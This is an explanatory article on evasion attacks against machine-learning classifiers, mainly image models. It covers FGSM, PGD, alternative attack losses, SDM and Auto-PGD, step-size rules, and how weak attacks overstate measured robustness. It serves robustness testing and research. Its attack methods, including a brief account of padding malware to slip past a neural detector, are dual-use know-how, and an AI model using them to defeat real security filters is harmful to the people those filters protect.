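# Complex evasion attack algorithms: why they find more adversarial examples and what they cost in testing

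## Evasion attacks and how their success is counted

An evasion attack alters an input to a trained machine-learning model at test time so that the model misjudges it, and leaves the model itself unchanged. For example, a spammer might reword a message until the filter lets it through, or a researcher might shift the pixels of a photograph, too slightly for a viewer to notice, until an image classifier labels it an ostrich. An altered input is an adversarial example if it stays within the attacker's limits and the model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term for images altered in this way in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies evasion as a violation of a system's integrity, alongside several forms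 of poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with training instead.

Some texts call an adversarial example a "malicious sample", but in computer security the phrase can also mean any piece of malware or spam message, altered or not. *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018) started with 200 malicious samples in this second sense. The researchers added bytes to each program to get it past MalConv, a neural network that detects malware, and measured the evasion rate, which is the share of programs that got through. The rate reached 60% when the researchers used gradients to choose the bytes. All 200 programs were malicious from the start, but only the altered ones that evaded MalConv were adversarial examples.

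### Limits on the attacker

An attacker without limits can always succeed, for example by replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog, so a test has to state what the attacker may do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask for a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and powers. They give the usual definition for images, in which an altered input x′ counts as an adversarial example if the model misclassifies it and its distance from the original x is at most ε (epsilon), the perturbation size. ε is kept small because a small change should not alter the correct answer.

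Most researchers measure the distance with one of four norms. The ℓ0 norm is the number of features (such as pixels or table columns) that the attacker changes. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, ℓ2 is their Euclidean length, and ℓ∞ is the size of the largest single change. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, a common value for small colour images, lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. An ℓ0 limit of 8 lets the attacker change up to eight pixels by any amount.

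These norms are a convenience, and Carlini and colleagues call the threat model highly limited and a poor match for real threats. A malware author, for example, does not care how many bytes she changes as long as the program still runs. Carlini and colleagues defend the norms because they make robustness well defined, and because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker too. However, a model that withstands tiny changes may still fail against that attacker.

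The attacker's knowledge matters as much as her powers. A white-box attacker sees the model's parameters and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only the model's answers. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume the attacker knows the defence fully, because secrecy about the method rarely lasts and because a model that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands a black-box one. The effort of a white-box attack is measured in passes (single forward or backward computations through the model), and that of a black-box attack in queries (single submitted inputs). Usage varies, however. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of more than a hundred attack implementations, uses "queries" for white-box passes.

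An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack is harder because it must produce one particular wrong answer.

### The search as a maximisation

Within such limits, attacking a model is an optimisation problem. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it in this form:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

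Here x is the original input, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and δ the attacker's change. L is the loss, which training reduces and which grows as the model's answer gets worse. For images, a second constraint keeps x + δ within the range of valid pixel values.

The gradient methods for this problem were developed within a few years. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradient descent under a distance limit to get malicious PDF files past detectors in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013. Szegedy and colleagues found imperceptible changes that fooled deep image networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) then reduced the search to a single step in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and Mądry and colleagues argued for taking many steps.

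The single step is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each feature, the rate at which the loss rises as that feature increases. An ℓ∞ limit lets each feature change by up to ε independently of the others, so FGSM adds ε to every feature with a positive gradient and subtracts ε from every feature with a negative one. The attack takes one forward and one backward pass.

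Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats a smaller version of the same step:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε. The projection Π returns the result to the nearest allowed input, which for an ℓ∞ limit means clipping each feature to within ε of its original value. PGD recomputes the gradient at every point, so the path can turn as the slope changes. In their tests on colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2 inside a limit of 8 (on a scale of 0 to 255). Four steps in a constant direction therefore reach the edge of the allowed set from its centre, and the remaining steps correct the path. The earlier algorithm of Biggio and colleagues also stepped along the gradient and returned to the permitted distance, but it scaled the gradient to unit length, whereas the later methods use its sign.

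### Why one step suffices for a linear model

A model with three features illustrates the effect of the step. Its score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, with weights (2, −3, 1), and a positive score means the correct class. Suppose an input scores 0.5 and the attacker may change each feature by at most 0.1, so ε = 0.1 in ℓ∞. Lowering the first feature by 0.1 reduces the score by 0.2, raising the second by 0.1 reduces it by 0.3, and lowering the third by 0.1 reduces it by 0.1. The score falls to 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so the model misclassifies the input.

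Each feature can contribute at most ε times the absolute value of its weight to the drop, so the largest drop any permitted change can cause is ε‖w‖₁, here 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 1) = 0.6. The FGSM step attains this maximum. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that FGSM is also exact for logistic regression. They trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary test images and 99% on images that FGSM had altered with ε = 0.25, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

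Random search does badly even on the toy model. If a tester moves each of the three features up or down by 0.1 at random, only one of the eight possible combinations lowers the score by more than 0.5, which is enough to change the answer. The odds get worse with more features because random changes largely cancel out, while the effect of changes chosen by the sign of each weight grows in proportion to the number of features.

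Elaborate attacks therefore have no advantage on linear models, but they can on deep networks. In a deep network, the gradient at the original image describes the loss only near that image. Farther away, the slope may change direction or flatten, so a single full-sized step along the initial gradient can miss an adversarial example that a path with changes of direction would reach.

Researchers disagree about how far deep networks depart from linearity. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the networks are nearly linear in practice, and that this is why adversarial examples exist. Their main evidence was the success of FGSM, which at ε = 0.25 made an undefended network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test. Many common networks are piecewise linear, which means they divide the input space into regions and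 are exactly linear inside each. If the linear account were right, an image and its FGSM version should share a region. In the test, they were in different regions, and the networks were more non-linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones. This is strong evidence against the assumption behind the linear account. FGSM can still be useful against undefended networks, because an approximate direction is enough when almost any change roughly that way crosses the decision boundary.

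Against a network trained to resist attack, FGSM's crude direction misses many adversarial examples that PGD finds. Mądry and colleagues trained such a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and attacked it with ε = 8. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. FGSM reduced that to 56.1%, PGD with 7 steps to 50.0%, and PGD with 20 steps to 45.8%. Only the search differed between these attacks. A tester who used only FGSM would have saved 38 passes per image but overestimated the network's robustness by about ten percentage points.

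Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the runs ended far apart but at very similar values of the loss. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better than PGD, though they granted that isolated and much more damaging inputs might exist where such searches do not reach. If the conjecture holds, the more complex gradient attacks of later years should find little that PGD misses. However, every run tried to increase the same loss function with the same kind of step, so the agreement among the runs is only weak evidence about attacks that use a different loss.

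### Success rates, smallest changes and the robustness curve

FGSM and PGD take ε as given and try to do the most damage inside it. Cinà and colleagues set these fixed-ε attacks apart from a family that solves the reverse problem:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to the model misclassifying x + δ

Some evasion attacks look for the smallest change to an input that makes the model misclassify it. Szegedy and colleagues originally posed the problem this way, with a chosen wrong class as the target. They could not solve it exactly because the loss of a deep network is not convex. Instead, they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the target class, and searched for a suitable weight.

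For the three-feature model the exact answers are easy to work out, and they show how much depends on the norm.

| Norm | Smallest change that brings the score from 0.5 to zero | How the attacker spends it |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 1 feature | moves any one feature far enough |
| ℓ1 | 0.167 | raises the second feature, which has the heaviest weight, and leaves the others alone |
| ℓ2 | 0.134 | moves all three in proportion to their weights |
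| ℓ∞ | 0.083 | moves all three by the same amount |

With ε = 0.1 the model fails in ℓ∞ and holds in ℓ2. A value of ε without its norm means nothing.

Two percentages summarize a fixed-ε test. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attack reaches its goal, and robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Cinà and colleagues define them so that they add up to 100%, so an input that the model already misclassified counts as a success with zero change. Other researchers attack only the inputs that the model first classified correctly; Carlini and colleagues note that practice varies. For the 20-step attack on the CIFAR-10 network, the first convention gives a success rate of 54.2%. The second gives about 47.5%, because the model classified 87.3% of the inputs correctly before the attack, and the attack reduced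 that by 41.5 percentage points (41.5/87.3).

Either figure describes a single ε. To see the rest, researchers plot robust accuracy against ε, in what some of them call a security evaluation curve and others a robustness–perturbation curve. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define it through smallest changes:

ρ(ε) = the share of test inputs whose smallest successful change is larger than ε

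At ε = 0 the curve gives the model's ordinary accuracy, and as ε grows it can only fall or stay level. For example, if the smallest successful changes for five images are 0 (already misclassified), 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09, robust accuracy is 80% at ε = 0, 40% at ε = 0.03 and zero at ε = 0.1. A smallest-change attack gives the whole curve in one run over the test set, whereas a fixed-ε attack has to run again for each value of ε.

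The curve also makes it easier to compare results reported in different measures. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) notes that some papers report the success rate at one ε, while others report the median size of the successful change. The first is a point on the curve, and the second is the ε at which half of the attacks succeed. The area under the curve summarizes an attack's strength without depending on a chosen ε. For a given model, a smaller area means a stronger attack.

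The choice of ε can decide which of two models ranks higher, because their curves may cross. Scionis and colleagues checked how often this matters on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image models. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, at one reference ε. When they moved ε beyond the reference value, 17 CIFAR-10 models shifted by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking. All ten models for ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, shifted by at least two places in the ℓ∞ ranking.

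### What a failed search leaves open

An adversarial example shows that the model is not robust at the input it came from, and anyone can confirm this by running the model on it and measuring the change. When a search fails, an adversarial example may still exist within ε that the attack missed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value. The same holds along the whole curve, because the change that an attack finds is never smaller than the smallest one that exists. The measured curve therefore lies on or above the true one, and a weaker attack pushes it higher. For many networks, a mathematical proof that no adversarial example exists is out of reach, so the tester can only search harder.

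Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, while the attacker needs only one that does. They illustrate the weakness of undirected testing with a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in tests on handwritten digits. Changes chosen by optimisation, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as strong left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got half of them right.

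A weak attack can make a network look more robust than it is, even when the attack uses gradients. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples and reported that its error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. This result is a valid upper bound on the network's robustness, but it is little guide to how the network handles other attacks. Mądry and colleagues later trained networks on FGSM examples with large ε and found no robustness against PGD. The networks had overfitted to the narrow set of changes that FGSM produces.

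Some overestimates of robustness are obvious from the reported numbers. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier paper that tested its defence only with FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could tell the ten classes apart. The paper had counted FGSM's failure to find adversarial examples as robustness.

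That case suggests a check for any curve. *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (2019) argues that every defence must fail once the permitted change is large enough, so if accuracy never reaches zero, the attack is probably failing to find good solutions and the evaluation is too optimistic. Carlini and colleagues add that success should rise with ε and that a many-step attack should beat a single step. These checks can expose a broken attack, but an attack that passes them may still be weak. On the CIFAR-10 network, 7-step PGD beat FGSM but missed adversarial examples for at least 4% of the test images, and PGD found these with 13 more steps.

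## What the attack is told to maximise

The PGD attacks described so far all increased cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise in training, but an attacker can maximise a different loss. An attack succeeds when a wrong class gets a higher score than the right one. Cross-entropy does not measure this directly, so a search can raise it at every step without changing the model's answer. Switching to a different loss takes almost no extra compute, because each step still needs one forward and one backward pass. On some models, the switch lowers measured robust accuracy by several percentage points.

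### Three loss functions

A classifier computes one score, or logit, for each class and picks the class with the highest. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p that add up to 1:

p(i) = exp z(i) / Σⱼ exp z(j)

Let y be the correct class and r its rival, the wrong class with the highest logit. Most attacks maximise one of three losses:

- cross-entropy: −log p(y)
- margin loss: z(r) − z(y)
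- difference-of-logits ratio (DLR): (z(r) − z(y)) / (z(1st) − z(3rd))

Here z(1st) and z(3rd) are the highest and third-highest logits of all.

Cross-entropy grows whenever the probability of the correct class falls, whichever classes gain from it. The margin loss, from Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), is the margin with its sign reversed, so it is positive exactly when the model is wrong. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) points out that the margin loss also equals cross-entropy plus log p(r), so the two losses differ only by the log of the rival's probability.

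Croce and Hein (2020) proposed DLR to make the loss independent of the scale of the logits. Their paper, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, also introduced AutoAttack. Suppose the logits are 40, 0 and −10, and the first class is correct. The margin loss is −40 and DLR is −40/50 = −0.8. Multiplying every logit by ten leaves the model's predictions and DLR unchanged, but the margin loss becomes −400. DLR also rises when the third-highest logit drops, which favours inputs where only two classes have relatively high logits.

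### Confident models and vanishing gradients

The gradient of cross-entropy is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits:

∇CE = (p(y) − 1) · ∇z(y) + Σ p(i) · ∇z(i), summed over all wrong classes i

When the model is very confident, every weight in this sum is close to zero. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a logit of 40 and the other class 0. The wrong class then has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, and both weights are about that size. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the rounding limit as 2⁻²³ (about 10⁻⁷) for 32-bit numbers and 2⁻⁵² (about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶) for 64-bit numbers. The gap between p(y) and 1 is smaller than both limits, so the computer stores p(y) as exactly 1, and the weight on the correct class becomes exactly zero.

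A 32-bit number can still hold the small weight on the wrong class, but the weight on the right class is lost to rounding because it is computed as a difference from 1. The attack then keeps the direction that raises the wrong logit and loses the one that lowers the right logit. The standard 16-bit format rounds both weights to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction. In 32 bits, both weights round to zero once the gap between the logits reaches roughly 100. The gradient of the margin loss is ∇z(r) − ∇z(y), so its weights stay at 1 and −1 however confident the model is.

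Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence. They ran 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy against 1,000 test images, first on the original model and then with all logits divided by 10, 100 or 1,000. Dividing the logits doesn't change the model's predictions, so its true robustness was the same in every run. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero on the original model, and PGD was ineffective, so the measured robust accuracy was too high. PGD gave a much more accurate estimate on rescaled copies.

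Attacks that look for the smallest change have the same problem. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) applied Carlini and Wagner's attack to two small CIFAR-10 networks. The attack succeeded on every image when its objective used logits, but failed on some when the objective used softmax probabilities or cross-entropy. All the images it failed on had a cross-entropy of zero.

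A gradient can cause problems for such an attack even when it does not round to zero, because a single constant c weights the loss against the size of the change throughout the search. Carlini and Wagner measured an average cross-entropy gradient of 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A c large enough to start the search is therefore about half a million times too large near the goal, where distance then has effectively no influence on the search. In their tests on handwritten digits, for targets of average difficulty, cross-entropy led to changes with a mean ℓ2 length of 4.35, against 3.47 for the logit margin. The attack did even worse with a margin computed from probabilities, succeeding in only 44% of cases, whereas the same formula on logits succeeded in all of them.

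Cross-entropy can also be fixed by rescaling the logits. Yu and colleagues describe a loss called MIFPE (for "minimise the impact of floating-point errors"), which divides all logits by the current gap between the top two before computing cross-entropy, so that the gap becomes 1. Logits of 40 and 0 become 1 and 0, the probabilities become 73% and 27%, and the weights in the gradient grow to about 0.27. Their own version, T-MIFPE, sets the gap to a value derived from an analysis of the rounding error. They report that it beat cross-entropy, the margin loss, DLR and the original MIFPE on three image datasets.

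### Inputs with a high loss and the right answer

Cross-entropy can also fail without rounding error, when the model is unsure. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a ten-class model. The two inputs below are altered versions of the same image, each within ε = 8/255 of it in ℓ∞, and the correct class is 4. The margin and DLR values follow from the paper's logits.

| | First input | Second input |
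|---|---|---|
| Probability of class 4 (correct) | 30.25% | 34.74% |
| Probability of class 6 (rival) | 20.24% | 57.45% |
| Other eight classes together | 49.5% | 7.8% |
| Cross-entropy | 1.196 | 1.057 |
| Margin loss | −0.402 | 0.503 |
| DLR | −0.358 | 0.135 |
| Model's answer | 4 (correct) | 6 (wrong) |

The first input has the higher cross-entropy because class 4 has less probability there, but the lost probability is spread over the nine other classes and none of them overtakes class 4. On the second input class 4 has more probability, but class 6 has most of the rest and overtakes it. An attack that keeps only the highest-loss input it has visited would discard this adversarial example and report a failure. The margin loss and DLR rank the two inputs correctly.

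With ten classes, a cross-entropy below log 2 (0.69) means the correct class has more than half of the probability, so the model must be right. A cross-entropy above log 10 (2.30) means the correct class has less than a tenth, so another class must have more and the model must be wrong. Between these values, the same cross-entropy can occur with a right or wrong prediction, depending on how the wrong classes share the remaining probability.

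The gradient weights show why a search ends up at inputs like the first. At that input, cross-entropy puts a weight of 0.20 on raising the logit of class 6 and a combined weight of 0.50 on raising the other eight, so only 29% of the upward push goes to the class that is close to winning. MIFPE raises that share to 63%, because here it enlarges the logits instead of shrinking them, and the margin loss raises it to 100%. Focusing on one class can also misdirect the search, since the class currently closest to winning may not be the easiest to reach.

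Liu and colleagues estimate that PGD gets stuck at such inputs on 1.5% to 3% of images. On a ResNet-18 network for CIFAR-10, PGD failed on 190 images that Carlini and Wagner's margin-based attack broke, and PGD's failed inputs had a cross-entropy 0.105 higher on average than the other attack's successful ones. On a larger network, ResNet-34, each attack missed a similar share of images that the other broke. Carlini and Wagner's attack alone broke 1.57% of test images, and PGD alone broke 1.84%.

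### Tests that change only the loss

To isolate the effect of the loss, researchers keep the rest of the attack fixed. Croce and Hein did this on 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. Their best version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the margin loss and 50.47% with DLR. The margin loss and DLR performed about equally on average, but on individual models the margin loss was up to 21% worse and never more than 5% better. This is a good reason to prefer DLR when a tester can run only one. The choice of loss made little difference for ℓ2 attacks.

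Xie and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100 steps of PGD on 29 of the top-ranked models on RobustBench, and added their own loss, the probability margin. This is p(r) − p(y), the margin loss measured in probabilities. On the first input in the example, its gradient gives class 6, the rival, about 82% of the upward push and the other classes the rest. Averaging their results over the models for each dataset gives these robust accuracies, where a lower figure means a stronger attack.

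| Dataset | Models | Cross-entropy | DLR | Margin | Probability margin | MIFPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 70.5% | 68.6% | 68.6% | 68.3% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 41.1% | 38.4% | 38.2% | 37.7% | 37.1% |
| ImageNet | 11 | 56.7% | 56.3% | 55.6% | 54.3% | 54.2% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that the probability margin outperforms cross-entropy, DLR and the margin loss on every model, and their results support this. In a separate comparison, however, MIFPE, a rescaled cross-entropy, beats the probability margin on 28 of the 29 models under plain PGD. It was the strongest single loss in this test, so much of ordinary cross-entropy's weakness seems to come from the scale of the logits.

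The ranking of the losses varies with the model and dataset. Cross-entropy beat DLR on eight of the 11 ImageNet models, but its average was worse because it did very badly on one of the others. *LP-BFGS attack* (2022), which tests an attack that changes only a limited number of pixels, found cross-entropy the weakest of three losses on CIFAR-10 and the strongest on ImageNet. In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021), the margin loss was the best of the three standard losses on 12 of 19 CIFAR-10 models, cross-entropy on four and DLR on three. The paper's new loss, Jitter, beat all three on every model. Jitter with 100 iterations also did better than DLR with ten times the budget, 1,000 model evaluations.

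Differences between the models probably explain why the probability margin succeeds when Carlini and Wagner's attack, with nearly the same formula, failed on more than half of its targets. Carlini and Wagner attacked ordinary networks, which are often extremely confident. On such networks the gradient of the probability margin vanishes, as the gradient of cross-entropy does. With logits of 40 and 0, its weights are about 8 × 10⁻¹⁸. The networks on RobustBench are trained on adversarial examples and tend to be much less confident. PGD also uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient does no harm until it rounds to zero. A tester who faces an unfamiliar and very confident model should not rely on the probability margin alone.

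Xie and colleagues built the loss into a full method, the probability margin attack (PMA). By default, it only lowers p(y) for the first 25 steps, then maximises p(r) − p(y) for the remaining 75. On all 29 models, robust accuracy was 0.01 to 0.55 percentage points lower under PMA than under an earlier attack with the same two-stage plan that used the logit margin instead. PMA came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on every model in 3% of the running time. Xie and colleagues claim that it surpassed AutoAttack on three CIFAR-10 models, but their results, to two decimal places, show it ahead on two and level on the third.

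The difference between losses may be larger on other images. Xie and colleagues collected a million photographs from the web and tested five ImageNet models on them, counting an attack as successful if it changed the model's original answer. Measured robustness was 3.56 to 11.86 points lower under PMA than under PGD on cross-entropy, with 100 steps for each attack.

### SDM and the change of loss between stages

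Liu and colleagues designed Sequential Difference Maximization, or SDM, to avoid high-loss inputs that are not adversarial. A run consists of cycles, each cycle of stages and each stage of steps. Every step is an ordinary PGD step, and each stage starts from the input that the previous one reached. Only the loss changes between stages:

1. Stage 1 maximises −p(y), which lowers the probability of the correct class.
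2. Every later stage n maximises a ratio, (p(r) − p(y)) / (p(r) − p(nth)), where p(nth) is the nth-highest probability. The ratio rises when the rival gains on the correct class, and also when the nth class loses probability. Stage 3 therefore pushes down the third-highest class, stage 4 the fourth-highest and so on, which frees probability for the rival.
3. After the last stage, a new cycle begins with stage 1.

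The ratio has this form while the model classifies the input correctly. Once the model misclassifies the input, the denominator changes so that a higher loss still means a lower nth probability. For a budget of 100 steps, Liu and colleagues recommend two cycles of five stages, with ten steps per stage.

On the first input in the example, the loss in stage 3 is (0.2024 − 0.3025) / (0.2024 − 0.0983) = −0.96, where 0.0983 is the probability of class 1. The attack can raise the loss by moving probability from class 4 to class 6, or by lowering the probability of class 1.

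The first two stages are close to older attacks. The gradient of −p(y) is the gradient of cross-entropy multiplied by p(y), so its signs are the same, and stage 1 takes the same ℓ∞ steps as PGD on cross-entropy. In stage 2, the rival is the second-highest class until the attack succeeds, so p(r) − p(2nd) is zero. This leaves only a constant of 10⁻¹⁰ in the denominator, which prevents division by zero. Dividing by a constant does not change the gradient's direction, so stage 2 maximises the probability margin, and the first two stages follow the same plan as PMA. The new element is the pressure on the third and lower classes.

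Liu and colleagues did not compare SDM with PMA, so it is unclear how much the later stages add. Their closest test split ten steps into either two stages of five or five stages of two. Five stages did better on all eight models. The average gain was 3.4 percentage points according to the individual results, although the paper's text gives 4.54. But the five-stage version uses only two steps to lower p(y) instead of five, so the gain may come from leaving cross-entropy sooner.

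The main tests used two architectures, three datasets and four kinds of adversarial training, with ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 500 steps per attack. Averaged over the four kinds of training, SDM's success rate against ResNet-34 was 54.3% on CIFAR-10, 77.4% on CIFAR-100 and 80.2% on Mini-ImageNet. Against the larger WideResNet-28-10, it was 56.6%, 77.7% and 79.1%. SDM beat APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, by 3.9 to 4.6 points, but beat Carlini and Wagner's attack by only 1.4 to 2.6 points. APGD's results stay close to those of PGD on cross-entropy, which suggests that APGD used cross-entropy too. If so, much of SDM's lead over APGD reflects the known weakness of that loss.

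Liu and colleagues also varied ε on models with standard adversarial training and state that SDM had the highest success rate at every value. Their own results contradict this:

| ε (ℓ∞) | CIFAR-10, APGD | CIFAR-10, SDM | CIFAR-100, APGD | CIFAR-100, SDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 31.81% | 33.21% | 59.61% | 62.87% |
| 8/255 | 57.28% | 58.79% | 78.20% | 80.63% |
| 12/255 | 79.79% | 80.16% | 90.40% | 91.46% |
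| 16/255 | 92.93% | 92.63% | 96.02% | 96.40% |
| 20/255 | 98.27% | 97.92% | 98.61% | 98.59% |
| 24/255 | 99.60% | 99.46% | 99.46% | 99.44% |

APGD does slightly better than SDM when ε is at least 16/255 on CIFAR-10 or 20/255 on CIFAR-100, but almost any attack succeeds at those sizes. SDM does better at the smaller values of ε that testers normally use.

The most important claim for a tester is that SDM comes within 0.25 percentage points of AutoAttack with 15–20% of the computation. The 0.25 is an average over eight ResNet-34 models attacked in ℓ∞, and the individual results confirm it. SDM was slightly ahead on two models and behind on six, by at most 0.67 points. Liu and colleagues don't break down the computation for these models, but they report running times for one ImageNet model, Swin-L, where SDM with 100 steps took 3.12 hours and AutoAttack took 111.92. The main tests used five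 times as many steps, which would bring SDM to about 14% of AutoAttack's time, close to the claimed range. On Swin-L, the success rate was 70.31% for SDM and 70.52% for AutoAttack.

All of these figures are Liu and colleagues' own. They chose the numbers of cycles, stages and steps by trying combinations on some of the CIFAR models they used in the comparison. They warn that new architectures or datasets may need fresh tuning.

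## Step sizes, starting points and target classes

An attack with a well-chosen loss can still miss an adversarial example because of its step size, starting point or target class. Plain PGD fixes its step size in advance, starts at or near the original input and accepts any wrong class. Newer attacks adjust the step size as they run, restart from other points, or target particular wrong classes.

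### Why a fixed step fails

Suppose an input has a single feature x that starts at 0, and the attacker may move it anywhere between −1 and 1. The margin loss is 0.03 − |x − 0.65|, so the model is wrong only when x is between 0.62 and 0.68. PGD moves x by a fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss.

With α = 0.25, x goes to 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, which is past the adversarial region. The slope there points back, so x alternates between 0.50 and 0.75 for the rest of the run. With α = 0.01, x first lands inside the region on step 63, so a run of 20 steps ends at 0.20 and fails. An attack that starts with α = 0.25 but halves its step after overshooting moves back 0.125 from 0.75 to 0.625, and succeeds on its fourth step.

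Running PGD for more steps does not always make up for a small step size. Suppose the loss also dips between 0.20 and 0.24 before rising again. PGD with α = 0.01 climbs to 0.20 and then oscillates around it, however many steps it takes. With α = 0.25, the first step jumps over the dip. Large steps are therefore useful early in a search and small ones near the end.

Unlike ordinary gradient steps, PGD's steps do not get shorter by themselves as the slope flattens near a peak, because they use only the sign of the gradient. PGD may therefore fail to converge even on convex problems, which have no false optima. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) shows that a sign step is an ordinary gradient step in which each feature's gradient is divided by its own absolute value. Tao and colleagues propose an attack, AdaMI, that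 scales each feature by an average of past values instead, and they prove that it converges on convex problems. The loss of a deep network is not convex, however, and they designed AdaMI mainly to produce adversarial examples that also fool other models.

### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein attribute PGD's failures to its step size, which is fixed and does not depend on the number of iterations available or on whether the loss is still rising. In their tests, the loss levelled off after a few iterations except with extremely small steps, which gave no better results. They propose Auto-PGD (APGD) as a remedy, in which the tester chooses only the number of iterations.

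Each iteration first computes an ordinary PGD step, z, and then combines it with the previous move:

z = Π(xₜ + η · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ)))

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + 0.75 · (z − xₜ) + 0.25 · (xₜ − xₜ₋₁))

The last term, called momentum, adds a quarter of the previous move, which steadies the path while the steps are large. The step size η starts at 2ε, which in ℓ∞ is enough to move a feature from one edge of its allowed range to the other.

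APGD reviews the step size at checkpoints. In a run of 100 iterations, these fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the reviews become more frequent as the run goes on. At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

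The second condition detects cycles that the first one misses. If the loss repeatedly rises for three steps and then falls back to where it started, exactly 75% of the steps raise it, but the search makes no progress.

Whenever APGD halves the step, it also returns to the input with the highest loss so far. In the one-feature example, a search that alternates between 0.50 and 0.75 raises the loss on only half its steps, so it meets the first condition for halving. The search then resumes from 0.75, where the loss is higher, with a smaller step. If APGD halves the step at each of the first seven checkpoints, η falls from 2ε to ε/64.

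The checkpoints scale with the iteration budget, so a run of 1,000 iterations keeps its large steps for longer than a run of 100. Croce and Hein found that the loss rises more slowly in the longer run but ends higher. A tester should choose the budget before the run, since stopping a long run early gives up the higher final loss.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, using three step sizes, each with and without momentum. On the 43 models from their comparison of losses, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. The models' average robust accuracy under APGD was 54.00%, 49.46% and 48.53%, respectively, which is 0.8, 1.0 and 1.9 percentage points lower than under the strongest single version of PGD. Switching APGD's loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered the average by 5.5 points, so the loss mattered more than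 the step rule on these models.

APGD did worse than PGD mainly on models with gradient masking, where the gradients are little use to an attack. A fixed step of 2ε worked best on these models, probably because steps that large amount to trying many distant points almost at random.

### Scaling the gradient

On a confident model, the cross-entropy gradient starts very small and can grow by several orders of magnitude during an attack. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) point out in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that this makes it hard to choose a step size. If an attack multiplies the raw gradient by a fixed number, its steps will be either far too short at the start or far too long at the end.

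Normalising the gradient removes the problem. Suppose the gradient is (0.004, −0.003, 0). There are three common ways to rescale it:

| Method | Result | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the signs | (1, −1, 0) | PGD and APGD in ℓ∞ |
| Divide by the Euclidean length | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | DDN and FMN |
| Divide by the largest absolute value | (1, −0.75, 0) | σ-zero |

A gradient a thousand times larger would give the same results. The last two methods also preserve the gradient's direction, whereas taking its sign does not. None of them helps when rounding has reduced the whole gradient to zero.

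### Solvers that adjust the allowed size

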